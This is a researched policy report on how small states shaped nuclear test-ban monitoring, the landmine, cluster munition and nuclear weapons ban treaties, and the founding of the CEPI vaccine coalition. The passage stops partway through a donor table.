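In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because nobody could yet check reliably that a country had stopped them. Experts from both blocs had met in Geneva in 1958 and discussed a network of about 170 listening posts. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian seismologist who took part in the later work, reports that such a network would have identified 90 per cent of earthquakes comparable to an explosion of five kilotons (the energy of 5,000 tons of conventional explosive) or more. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest. Soviet experts expected about 20 such visits a year and American experts about 100. Better seismology would therefore reduce the number of foreign inspectors a country had to admit.

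Governments also gave unreliable information about their own tests. After the first fully contained underground explosion, in Nevada in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it only within 400 kilometres. When scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres.

Seismologists begin by locating the event. An underground disturbance sends out compression waves, called P waves, and slower shear waves. The gap between their arrivals gives the distance to the source, just as the delay between lightning and thunder gives the distance to a storm. A computer can then use arrival times from several stations to find where and when the event occurred. An event near a known test site gets more attention than one on an active fault under the Pacific.

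They then estimate its depth. Some P waves travel upwards first, bounce off the surface and reach the station after the direct wave. If the source is 30 kilometres down, this echo arrives roughly eight seconds later. The deepest hole ever drilled is about 12 kilometres, and test shafts are much shallower, so an event that is clearly deeper must be natural. This rules out many earthquakes as possible tests, but others are shallow, and their echoes blend into the direct wave.

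The most useful way to tell a shallow earthquake from an explosion is to compare two magnitudes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction from a small source within a fraction of a second. An earthquake is a slip along a fault that may be kilometres long, and it puts more of its energy into slow waves that travel along the surface. Seismologists calculate the body-wave magnitude from P waves with a period of about one second, and the surface-wave magnitude from waves with a period of about 20 seconds. If an earthquake and an explosion both have a body-wave magnitude of 5, the earthquake's surface-wave magnitude will usually be well above 4 and the explosion's below 4. Both scales are logarithmic, so a difference of one unit means surface waves ten times as high. The comparison is less reliable for small events, whose surface waves disappear into background noise. North Korea's first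 explosions also made stronger surface waves than the usual rule predicts.

An array, which is a group of seismometers connected to one centre, can detect smaller events than a single instrument. A distant wave reaches the seismometers at different times, so a computer shifts each recording to correct for the delay and then adds the recordings. The signal grows in proportion to the number of instruments, N, while the noise, which differs from place to place, grows only with √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by up to √N. With 25 instruments, this is a factor of five, or 0.7 of a magnitude unit. In hard rock, an explosion ten times as powerful has a magnitude about 0.75 higher, so the array can ideally detect an explosion about an eighth the size of the smallest that a single instrument could detect. The computer can also use the delays to work out which direction the wave came from.

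### The Group of Scientific Experts

By 1973 seismologists had been meeting occasionally in Geneva for 15 years. After that summer's meeting, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers at the Swedish defence institute, concluded that these meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from the diplomats. Sweden proposed one, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Swedes chaired it for its full 20 years, first Ulf Ericsson and then, from 1983, Dahlman. Frode Ringdal of Norway was its scientific secretary throughout. Both Soviet and American scientists took part.

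The group's first report, in 1978, described a network of more than 50 stations. Each would routinely send a few measurements of every signal it detected, and full recordings only on request. International data centres would combine the results. The group tested this design in three large trials, using mostly natural earthquakes. In *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*, Romney, Huszar and colleagues describe an early exchange in which 37 countries sent reports over the circuits that weather services used. The first large trial took place in 1984. In the second, in 1991, participants exchanged full recordings and sent them to centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area. The third began in 1995 with a single prototype centre in Virginia, which catalogued 99,212 events before it closed in 2000.

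The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated on a complete test ban from 1976 to 1979 but did not conclude one. Talks on the 1996 treaty opened in the Geneva disarmament conference only in 1994. By then the group had worked for 18 years, much of that time with little prospect of a treaty. When the end of the Cold War made one possible, the diplomats had a design that scientists from both sides had already tried out together, and they finished the text in under three years. Ringdal (1996) gave the group much of the credit for making seismology the most developed of the treaty's four monitoring technologies. He was not a neutral judge, and most histories of the group are by people who served on it. Without the group, the United States would still have had its own worldwide network of seismic stations, but other governments would have had less reason to rely on it, and Moscow would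 have had no part in its design.

### An American array in Norway

Norway's main contribution began as an American project. In 1967 the United States proposed building a large seismic array in the south-east of the country, where the rock is well suited to recording seismic waves from the Soviet Union. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna recount in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the Norwegian parliament approved the agreement in 1968 unanimously and without debate. The agreement allowed Norway to share the data openly. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid to build and operate the array, which had 22 groups of seismometers spread over an area 110 kilometres across. NORSAR, the institution that ran it, opened in 1970.

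In 1976 ARPA decided to cut the array to seven groups. The NORSAR staff used some of the spare instruments to try a much smaller design. With only six seismometers in an area about two kilometres wide, they located earthquakes a median of 30 kilometres from the positions given by the whole Nordic network, which were themselves often uncertain by 10 to 30 kilometres. A permanent version with 25 instruments opened in 1985, and delegates and experts from 41 countries came to see it. Finland and Germany later got similar arrays. ARPA covered NORSAR's expenses for this project too, around six million kroner a year in the mid-1980s, and the US Department of Energy supplied equipment.

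NORSAR is therefore a poor example of what Norwegian money can do. When parliament approved the array, Norway had not yet found its first large oil field, and the United States had the greater interest in Soviet tests. Norway contributed a good location, a reliable partner for Washington and, soon, scientists who improved on the American design. Norway also published the results and took them to Geneva, which made them useful to countries that did not trust American intelligence. The Norwegian foreign ministry later paid for much of the work, but it reduced this funding for many years after 1999 and has only recently restored it to about the 1999 level in real terms.

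### The monitoring system and North Korea

The test-ban treaty bans every nuclear explosion, and its monitoring system closely follows the expert group's plan. The group planned its third trial with 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations, and the treaty provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. The negotiators added three other monitoring technologies.

| Type of station | Number | What it detects |
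|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Waves in the ground, reported continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Waves in the ground, reported on request |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, xenon gas |

The test-ban monitoring network has 337 facilities, including 16 laboratories, and 303 of them were officially certified by late 2021. The large Norwegian array was the first, in 2000. Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but not whether it was nuclear. *A Treaty's Testing Times* (Dahlman, 2006) explains that radionuclide stations look for the distinctive fallout of a nuclear explosion.

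North Korea has given the system its most important practical test. The network detected all six North Korean explosions between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. Its stations found radioactive xenon less consistently, detecting it after the 2006 and 2013 tests but not after the 2009 test. Under the treaty, member states decide whether an event was a violation, so a country without its own experts has to rely on somebody else's. NORSAR analyses events for Norway and has helped Central Asian countries do their own analysis.

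North Korea tested despite the detection system, but the system made the tests impossible to dispute, which gave the Security Council a firmer basis for sanctions.

### Why the treaty is not in force

The test ban treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga became the 179th party in the summer of 2026, but it is not one of the nine countries whose ratification is still needed.

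Most governments have observed the test ban anyway. There were more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty opened for signature in 1996 and fewer than 12 in the 30 years since. The monitoring system cannot have caused most of this fall, because the Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before talks on the treaty began. *Good news* (Lendon, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the current period without a nuclear test became the longest since 1945.

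By then both Washington and Moscow had threatened to end it. In October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle whether Trump meant explosions. A week later President Putin told the Russian military to start preparing for tests. His deputy foreign minister said Russia would resume them only if the United States did so first (AP, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

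The United States also says that China and Russia have been testing in secret, which both deny. Early in 2026 it accused China of conducting a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by its director Daryl Kimball, describes the data from the monitoring system and other civilian networks as inconclusive. NORSAR, which the Pentagon once paid to watch Soviet tests, has helped outsiders check the American claim by publishing its own assessment.

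The Lop Nur dispute shows fairly well how far technical work can go without the consent of the great powers. Scientists from small states helped to build a system that operates before its treaty is in force, detects explosions far smaller than most past tests, and gives every member evidence that no single government controls. They still needed American money and Soviet cooperation. The system cannot settle the hardest cases, in which a country sets off a very small explosion or muffles a larger one inside an underground cavity. In the autumn of 2026 American officials described an experiment of this kind in Nevada, which used conventional explosives and was meant to improve detection (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). If seismology leaves doubt, inspectors need to visit the site, which the treaty allows only once it is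 in force.

Kimball therefore proposed that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary measures at their test sites in the meantime. He spoke in October 2026 at a UN briefing that Austria helped organise, so small states are still pressing the issue. The next month Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They announced no arms control talks and, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), set no date for the dialogue.

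## Norway and Austria in the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, so any one of its roughly 60 members can block an agreement. In August 1996 India refused to accept the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Australia had to take it to the UN General Assembly for a vote. In October, Canada, Austria, Norway and other governments began work outside the conference on a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Norway started similar talks on cluster munitions ten years later. Norway and Austria then hosted conferences that led to a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which Austria joined and Norway did not.

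### Negotiating without the great powers

Diplomats call this approach humanitarian disarmament. The sponsors gather governments that already want a ban, set a deadline, and adopt rules that let a two-thirds majority approve the text. A reluctant great power may attend and argue, but it has no veto. Campaign groups and the Red Cross sit in on the talks, supply evidence about injuries, and press ministers at home. If the great powers stay out, the sponsors finish the treaty anyway and hope the ban will shame those powers into restraint.

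The approach also changes who counts as an expert. In ordinary arms control, generals judge how a limit would affect the balance of forces, but surgeons, mine clearers and survivors know more about what a weapon does to people. The Red Cross also addressed the military argument by commissioning a review of 26 wars, which concluded in 1996 that anti-personnel mines had seldom made much difference to the outcome.

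The landmine treaty covers any mine that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off, according to RBC's *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам* (2026). An agreement of May 1996 had covered only mines "primarily" designed to work that way, so a government could keep a mine by claiming that it had another main purpose. The International Committee of the Red Cross pressed for an unambiguous definition, according to its history *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, and the negotiators dropped the word "primarily".

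| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conference | Ottawa, October 1996 | Oslo, February 2007 | Oslo, March 2013 |
| Text adopted | Oslo, September 1997 | Dublin, May 2008 | New York, July 2017 |
| In force | March 1999 | August 2010 | January 2021 |
| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112 | 75 |
| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Parties among the ten small states compared in this report | 8 | 8 | 3 |

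Austria, Ireland and New Zealand belong to all three treaties. Finland left the landmine treaty and never joined the other two, and Singapore belongs to none of them.

### The Ottawa process

Canada invited about 50 sympathetic governments to Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the meeting, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Austria agreed to write the first draft. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly called for a ban by 155 votes to none, with 10 abstentions, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Ottawa Process*.

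Austria drafted a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines within weeks, and 111 governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997. Many of them disliked the draft, and they sent the Austrians back to rework it (Walkling 1997, *111 States Consider Draft Treaty Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines*). By June, when 153 governments and 138 non-governmental organisations met in Brussels, delegates were working from what they called the "Austrian Text" (Arms Control Association, *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*). The Austrian draft became the basis of the final treaty (Maresca 2009, *Expert Meeting on the Convention for the Prohibition of Antipersonnel Mines*).

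Norway hosted the last round of negotiations from 1 to 18 September 1997, and a South African ambassador, Jacob Selebi, chaired it. At least 89 states took part and another 31 observed, according to Peace Magazine. The United States, which had joined only in August, wanted an exception for Korea, a delay of several years, and permission to keep the anti-personnel mines that it packs together with anti-tank mines. The other delegations refused, and the Americans left. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, found that their departure did not change the substance of the text. President Clinton said the ban would expose American forces to unacceptable risks (RFE/RL 1997). A week after the conference, Norway's ambassador in Geneva sent the finished treaty to the Conference on Disarmament. In December, 122 states signed it in Ottawa.

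Canada deserves most of the credit for starting the landmine treaty process, and it is not a small state. It had 30 million people and a seat in the G7. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, took the political risk of setting a date for signing the treaty. Austria's drafting work was harder to replace than it looks, because the 14-month deadline left little time for a drafting committee. But Belgium, which had already banned mines at home, could probably have produced a text too.

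Norway could ask others to give up mines because it had destroyed its own 160,000 by 1996. No land under its control contained mines, yet between 1997 and 2005 it spent 200 million dollars on mine clearance and related work abroad, according to the Norwegian Embassy in Ukraine. It was still paying for work in 20 countries two decades after the landmine treaty. This is fairly good evidence against the prediction that small states will leave the expense to others, although this kind of aid also brings prestige.

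### The Oslo process on cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Those that fail to explode act like landmines. In 2006 Israel fired about four million submunitions into southern Lebanon, and hundreds of thousands did not go off.

In November 2006, governments meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, then invited willing states to Oslo. Forty-nine came in February 2007, and 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. After further meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin on 30 May 2008. Norway, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand led the process with Mexico,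 Peru and the Holy See.

The main dispute was whether to ban all cluster munitions or only unreliable ones. Several governments, including Norway's, owned a newer Israeli-designed submunition, the M85, which was meant to destroy itself if it failed to explode on landing. In tests, only about one in a hundred failed. But when the charity Norwegian People's Aid counted duds in Lebanon with a scientist from Norway's defence research establishment and a British bomb-disposal expert, they found a failure rate of about one in ten. This discredited the idea that a government could keep its stocks by setting a maximum failure rate.

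The treaty therefore bans the M85 along with older types. It exempts only weapons that avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and leave few duds. To qualify, a weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to find a single target, and have electronic devices that destroy or disable it if it fails. Britain had hoped to keep some of its stocks, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave them up during the Dublin talks. France, Germany and Japan also signed.

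America's allies wanted assurance that they could still fight beside American forces, so the cluster munitions treaty allows military cooperation with countries outside it. The meaning of that clause is disputed. Human Rights Watch complained that some governments read it as letting them store or transport another country's cluster munitions, or even call in strikes (Common Dreams, 2009). Norway read it more strictly, and the United States removed its cluster munitions from Norwegian depots in 2010. It had removed its anti-personnel mines from Norway in 2002 for the same reason. Few other actions by a great power can be traced so directly to these treaties, though the United States only moved the weapons and did not give them up.

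Wealth helped but was not essential. Norway could pay for conferences, research and travel for poorer delegations, and its ministry had worked with the same aid groups for years, perhaps partly because trust is high in Norwegian society. But Peru and Mexico were in the core group without either advantage.

### Casualties, stockpiles and producers

In 1997 observers estimated that landmines killed or injured 26,000 people a year. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the campaigners' annual survey, counted 6,929 casualties of mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Comparing these figures exaggerates the improvement, because the first is an estimate and the second includes only recorded cases. Casualties have also risen recently. The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026) gives about 4,700 for 2022.

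Much of the harm comes from people the treaty does not bind. Myanmar, with 1,891 casualties in 2025, and Syria, with 1,602, are not parties to it. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) attributes 2,077 casualties in 2024 to improvised mines. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020.

The stockpile figures are better evidence that the treaties had an effect. Ninety-four countries have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines under the landmine treaty. Campaigners estimated that the world had about 260 million mines in stockpiles in the late 1990s and under 50 million in recent years, so treaty members account for only part of the fall. The rest reflects destruction by countries outside the treaty, including Russia and China, and lower estimates of how many mines those countries ever had. Parties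 to the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all their declared stocks, which contained 179 million submunitions, according to the Danish charity DanChurchAid.

The number of producers has also fallen. When the Dublin talks opened, Human Rights Watch's *Types of Cluster Munitions in Global Stockpiles* (2008) listed 34 countries that had made cluster munitions. UN News (2025) reported that 18 had stopped and that all but Argentina had joined the treaty. Another 18 either make the weapons or have not ruled it out. A small, rich and well-run state does not necessarily favour disarmament. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) names Singapore among these 18, and Singapore was also on the 2025 list for landmines, although nobody has found recent evidence of production there.

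Human Rights Watch's *cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) records no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party to the treaty since 2008. Many of these countries would never have used them anyway. Britain is a more informative case, because it fired them in Iraq in 2003 and has since fought in Libya, Iraq and Syria without them. But by then it also had precise bombs that could serve many of the same purposes.

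### Whether stigma restrains countries that never signed

Campaigners argue that the bans have made these weapons shameful everywhere. In Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), they point out that Israel and Cambodia, neither of which has joined the cluster munitions treaty, protested when they thought others had used the weapons against them. A government that protests like this accepts that using the weapon is wrong, at least when others do it. But Israel used cluster munitions heavily in 2006, and its protest has not stopped it from making more. It announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but it has since agreed a three-year production contract with the United States, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026).

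The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, before the Ottawa process began, so the Mine Ban Treaty cannot have caused that decision. The treaty may have helped to keep the policy in place for the next 32 years, but in November 2024 the United States announced a shipment of mines to Ukraine. It had already sent Ukraine at least seven shipments of cluster munitions between July 2023 and October 2024. Some of these apparently crossed Germany, which is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

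Russia argues that cluster munitions are lawful and that any harm comes from improper use, according to The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. Five countries used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine.

The two treaties Petrova studied therefore seem to restrain states that haven't joined, as long as those states have good substitutes for the banned weapons and are not fighting a large land war. Stigma makes the weapons more embarrassing to use, but that usually won't stop a government that fears defeat.

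### Finland, Poland and the Baltic states leave

In March 2025 Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty, becoming the first state to withdraw from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Within months Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had given notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026.

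The states that withdrew from the landmine treaty gave much the same reason. Russia had never joined it and had laid mines extensively in Ukraine, and their armies might have to defend long borders against Russia. President Alexander Stubb said that Finland faced no immediate military threat but had seen how Russia fights. He promised that Finland would not use the mines in peacetime. The Finnish parliament approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. Trust in the Finnish state and its defence forces probably made it easier for voters to accept that the military needed the mines, and it did not produce support for disarmament.

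All five except Estonia have begun to produce or acquire mines, or have said they intend to. Poland wants almost 15 million, and Finland plans to start making one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012, so the new ones would roughly replace them. UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026) reports that Lithuania plans to spend hundreds of millions of euros on mines.

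Ukraine remains a party to the Ottawa Treaty. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow. A country may withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, the withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends. Human Rights Watch found that Ukraine has made, acquired and used new mines in breach of its obligations.

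Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the landmine campaign, doubts that mines would help the countries that left the treaty. She argues that drones now dominate the fighting in Ukraine and that mines cannot stop them. The Finnish and Polish general staffs disagree, and they have more reason than most to study the question. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argued instead that the treaty exists to govern conduct in war, so a state that keeps it in peacetime and drops it when war seems likely defeats its purpose.

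Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said publicly that he regretted Finland's decision. Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and Finland's is about 1,340, so Norway gives up less by keeping the promise. The withdrawals are a serious loss, but the treaty has not collapsed. Lebanon joined during a conflict, and 162 countries remain members.

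### From Oslo to the nuclear ban treaty

In March 2013 Norway hosted a conference in Oslo that dealt only with what a nuclear explosion would do to people. Delegates from 127 states came, including India and Pakistan, but the five permanent members of the Security Council stayed away. Physicians, relief agencies and scientists described the effects. Eide, then serving an earlier term as Norway's foreign minister, concluded that no state or international body could cope with the immediate emergency. Mexico hosted a second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, and 146 states attended.

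Austria held the third conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Vienna in December 2014, with 158 states. The United States and Britain attended for the first time. Austria issued a pledge there to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons. International law already banned biological and chemical weapons completely but had no comparable ban on nuclear ones. Eventually 127 governments endorsed the pledge. It was Austria's most important contribution, because it turned a series of talks about humanitarian effects into a campaign for a treaty.

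In October 2016 a General Assembly committee voted to open negotiations by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. A Costa Rican diplomat, Elayne Whyte, chaired them. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, which took part because its parliament insisted, voted against it. Singapore abstained, saying that the text did not reflect its concerns. The treaty bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, and requires members to help victims of past use and testing.

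### Alliance pressure on Norway and Sweden

Norway hosted the first conference, but a Conservative-led government replaced Labour in October 2013. The new government declined to endorse Austria's pledge and stopped funding the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which Norwegian grants had helped to build. It also voted against the negotiations and did not take part in them.

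The United States also pressed its NATO allies, sending them a paper in October 2016 that urged them to vote against negotiating a treaty banning nuclear weapons and to boycott the talks if they began. NATO relies on nuclear deterrence, and a member that joined the treaty could no longer support planning for nuclear use. Norway's Labour Party returned to power in 2021 and sent observers to the first two meetings of the treaty's parties, but Norway still has not joined. NATO membership therefore seems to explain Norway's absence better than the party in power does.

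Sweden was outside NATO in 2017 and voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. That summer the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the American defence secretary, James Mattis, had warned his Swedish counterpart that signing could damage military cooperation. The government asked a retired diplomat, Lars-Erik Lundin, to review whether Sweden should join. He advised against it in January 2019, and in July the foreign minister, Margot Wallström, announced that Sweden would not sign for the time being. Lundin also criticised the treaty's drafting and its relation to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so American pressure was not the only reason. Sweden joined NATO in 2024.

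Switzerland also voted for the treaty and then decided not to join, although it has no alliance to protect. Part of its reasoning was that it might want help from a nuclear-armed state if it were attacked. The three small rich states that did join, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, are all outside NATO and far less exposed to Russia than Finland. The United States had already suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand in 1986 because New Zealand would not admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons.

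### A ban that the owners of the weapon reject

No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, down from about 15,000 when the treaty was adopted, but the decline comes from the United States and Russia dismantling old warheads they had already retired. Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute writes in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) that the total is on the verge of rising. Yusupov (2026) notes in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that the nuclear-armed states have also increased their spending.

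The landmine treaty did much of its good within its member states, which destroyed their mines and cleared their land. Of the 54 countries and areas with casualties in 2025, 39 are parties, so the treaty would have saved lives even without influencing non-members. Members of the nuclear treaty have no warheads to destroy, so nearly all of its effect on the risk of nuclear war has to come from influencing countries that reject it. The Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI faces a similar difficulty, since neither country has a leading developer.

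The experience with mines does not suggest that such influence would be strong, and a partial ban achieves less for nuclear weapons than for mines. Farmers are much safer if 160 countries have no mines, but promises by 75 countries not to build nuclear weapons leave the world about as dangerous as before, since most of those countries had no plans to build them.

Supporters reply that everyone would suffer from a nuclear war, so countries without the weapons have a right to make rules about them. At a meeting in March 2025, the parties to the nuclear ban treaty declared that deterrence depends on the existence of nuclear risk, which threatens everyone's survival (MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025)). This is a good argument for giving these countries a say, but it is not evidence that the nuclear powers will listen to them.

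They also argue that governments can choose to give up nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan, which presided over the March meeting, gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after more than 450 nuclear tests there (The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025)). South Africa dismantled its own bombs. But both countries acted in the early 1990s, when their political systems were changing and long before the ban treaty existed.

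American lobbying is stronger evidence for the supporters, since the United States would hardly have campaigned against a treaty it thought irrelevant. In a paper to NATO, it warned that a ban could affect countries that never joined. But the paper was mainly about whether allies would keep hosting American weapons and helping to plan their use. The treaty's most realistic targets are therefore allies such as Belgium and Germany, where the United States keeps nuclear bombs. None of these host countries has joined so far, but if one did, the bombs would have to leave, much as American mines and cluster munitions left Norway.

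Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, who include five of the nuclear powers, have now failed three times in a row to agree on a review, most recently in May 2026 (Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026)). These failures have weakened the objection, once made by critics of the nuclear ban treaty, that the ban distracted from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. ICAN blames the failures on the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies. Wan, who is not a campaigner, thinks the ban treaty's scientific advisory group could be a model for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the ban may prove useful even to governments that will never sign it.

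The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, with 75 parties and 26 countries that had signed but not ratified. South Africa presided, and delegates were due to finish on 4 December with an action plan for the next five years (UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026)). In the opening debate, members called for wider membership, a way to verify disarmament, and help for people harmed by nuclear tests (VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*). Members can start helping those people without the nuclear powers, but they cannot verify that a warhead has been dismantled until a nuclear-armed country agrees to take part.

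## Norway and the coalition that funds epidemic vaccines

Norway could help pay for epidemic vaccines without the consent of any great power. In January 2017 it launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) with India, the Gates Foundation, the British medical charity Wellcome and the World Economic Forum. CEPI, a non-profit association based in Oslo, pays laboratories and companies to develop vaccines against diseases that might cause epidemics. By late 2019 Norway had promised CEPI more money than any other donor had.

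### Why companies neglect these vaccines

Developing a vaccine typically takes ten years and $500 million to $1 billion, according to *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* (Bernasconi, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2019). A company recovers that money through years of sales. This works for measles, because almost every child needs the vaccine. Lassa fever and Nipah virus cause irregular outbreaks, mostly in countries that cannot pay much, and nobody knows which virus will spread next. Trials are also difficult, because researchers can measure protection directly only while the disease is spreading. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16, expert panels complained that Merck and GSK had shelved two promising vaccines, according to *Vaccines as Epidemic Insurance*. Merck obtained a licence for its vaccine in 2019.

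In *Financing Vaccines for Global Health Security*, Vu, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) calculated the returns investors could expect from 141 early vaccine projects against nine such diseases. They assumed each project costs $250 million up to the end of phase 2, the mid-sized human trials that test safety and immune response, and that 32 per cent of projects get that far. At realistic prices and outbreak rates, a successful vaccine would earn about $1 million a year in profit, worth $7.6 million at the time of approval. The expected income from one project is therefore 0.32 × $7.6 million, or $2.4 million. The table shows how a grant changes the company's financial position, in millions of dollars.

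| Who pays the development cost | Company's cost | Expected income | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | 250 | 2.4 | −247.6 |
| Company and public funder, half each | 125 | 2.4 | −122.6 |
| Public funder alone | 0 | 2.4 | +2.4 |

A company has a financial reason to take part only if someone else pays nearly all the costs. To break even alone, it would need a successful vaccine to be worth $772 million, about a hundred times its estimated value. These figures predate Covid-19, and Vu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the economic climate had since changed significantly. But the Federation of American Scientists' later *Pandemic Readiness Requires Bold Federal Financing for Vaccines* still estimates that 20 years of revenue would cover only half of the upfront research costs.

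A vaccine that Norway could not justify funding alone may still be worth its cost to the world as a whole. At $250 million per project and a 32 per cent success rate, a funder pays about $780 million for each success. Bernasconi and colleagues put the cost of the West African epidemic at over $53 billion. If a vaccine halved the cost of a similar epidemic, it would be worth paying for if the chance of that epidemic was above 3 per cent. Norway's proportional share of the benefit would be just over $100 million even if the epidemic were certain, far less than the $780 million cost.

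### From the Ebola epidemic to an office in Oslo

In 2014 about 15 Ebola vaccines were in preclinical development. Field trials still took a year to start, and more than 11,000 people died in the epidemic. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health was a central partner in the trial in Guinea that found one vaccine to be nearly 100 per cent effective.

Four independent reviews then called for a new way to stimulate such vaccines. The idea gained momentum at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Oslo in October 2015 (Halabi, Gostin and colleagues, 2023, *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships*), and the founders developed it further at Davos three months later. John-Arne Røttingen, who had directed infection control at the Norwegian institute, became CEPI's first chief executive. He told the University of Oslo that people had struggled for several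 years to create CEPI. He later ran Norway's Research Council, became the foreign ministry's ambassador for global health, and now heads Wellcome. Børge Brende, then foreign minister, co-authored the article announcing CEPI in *The Lancet* (Brende, Farrar and colleagues, 2017, *CEPI*) and left office that year to run the World Economic Forum. These careers are consistent with the argument that a few well-connected people can get a lot done in a small country.

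The Norwegian institute gave CEPI offices and administrative help for its first few years. At the launch, CEPI (2017) reported that Norway was preparing to give a billion kroner, then about $120 million, over five years. Japan offered $125 million over the same period, Wellcome and the Gates Foundation $100 million each, and Germany a first €10 million. India was still settling its contribution and does not appear in the list of investors that Bernasconi and colleagues published almost three years later.

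| Donor, November 2019 | Promised (US$ million) | Share of total | US$ per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 192 | 26% | 36 |
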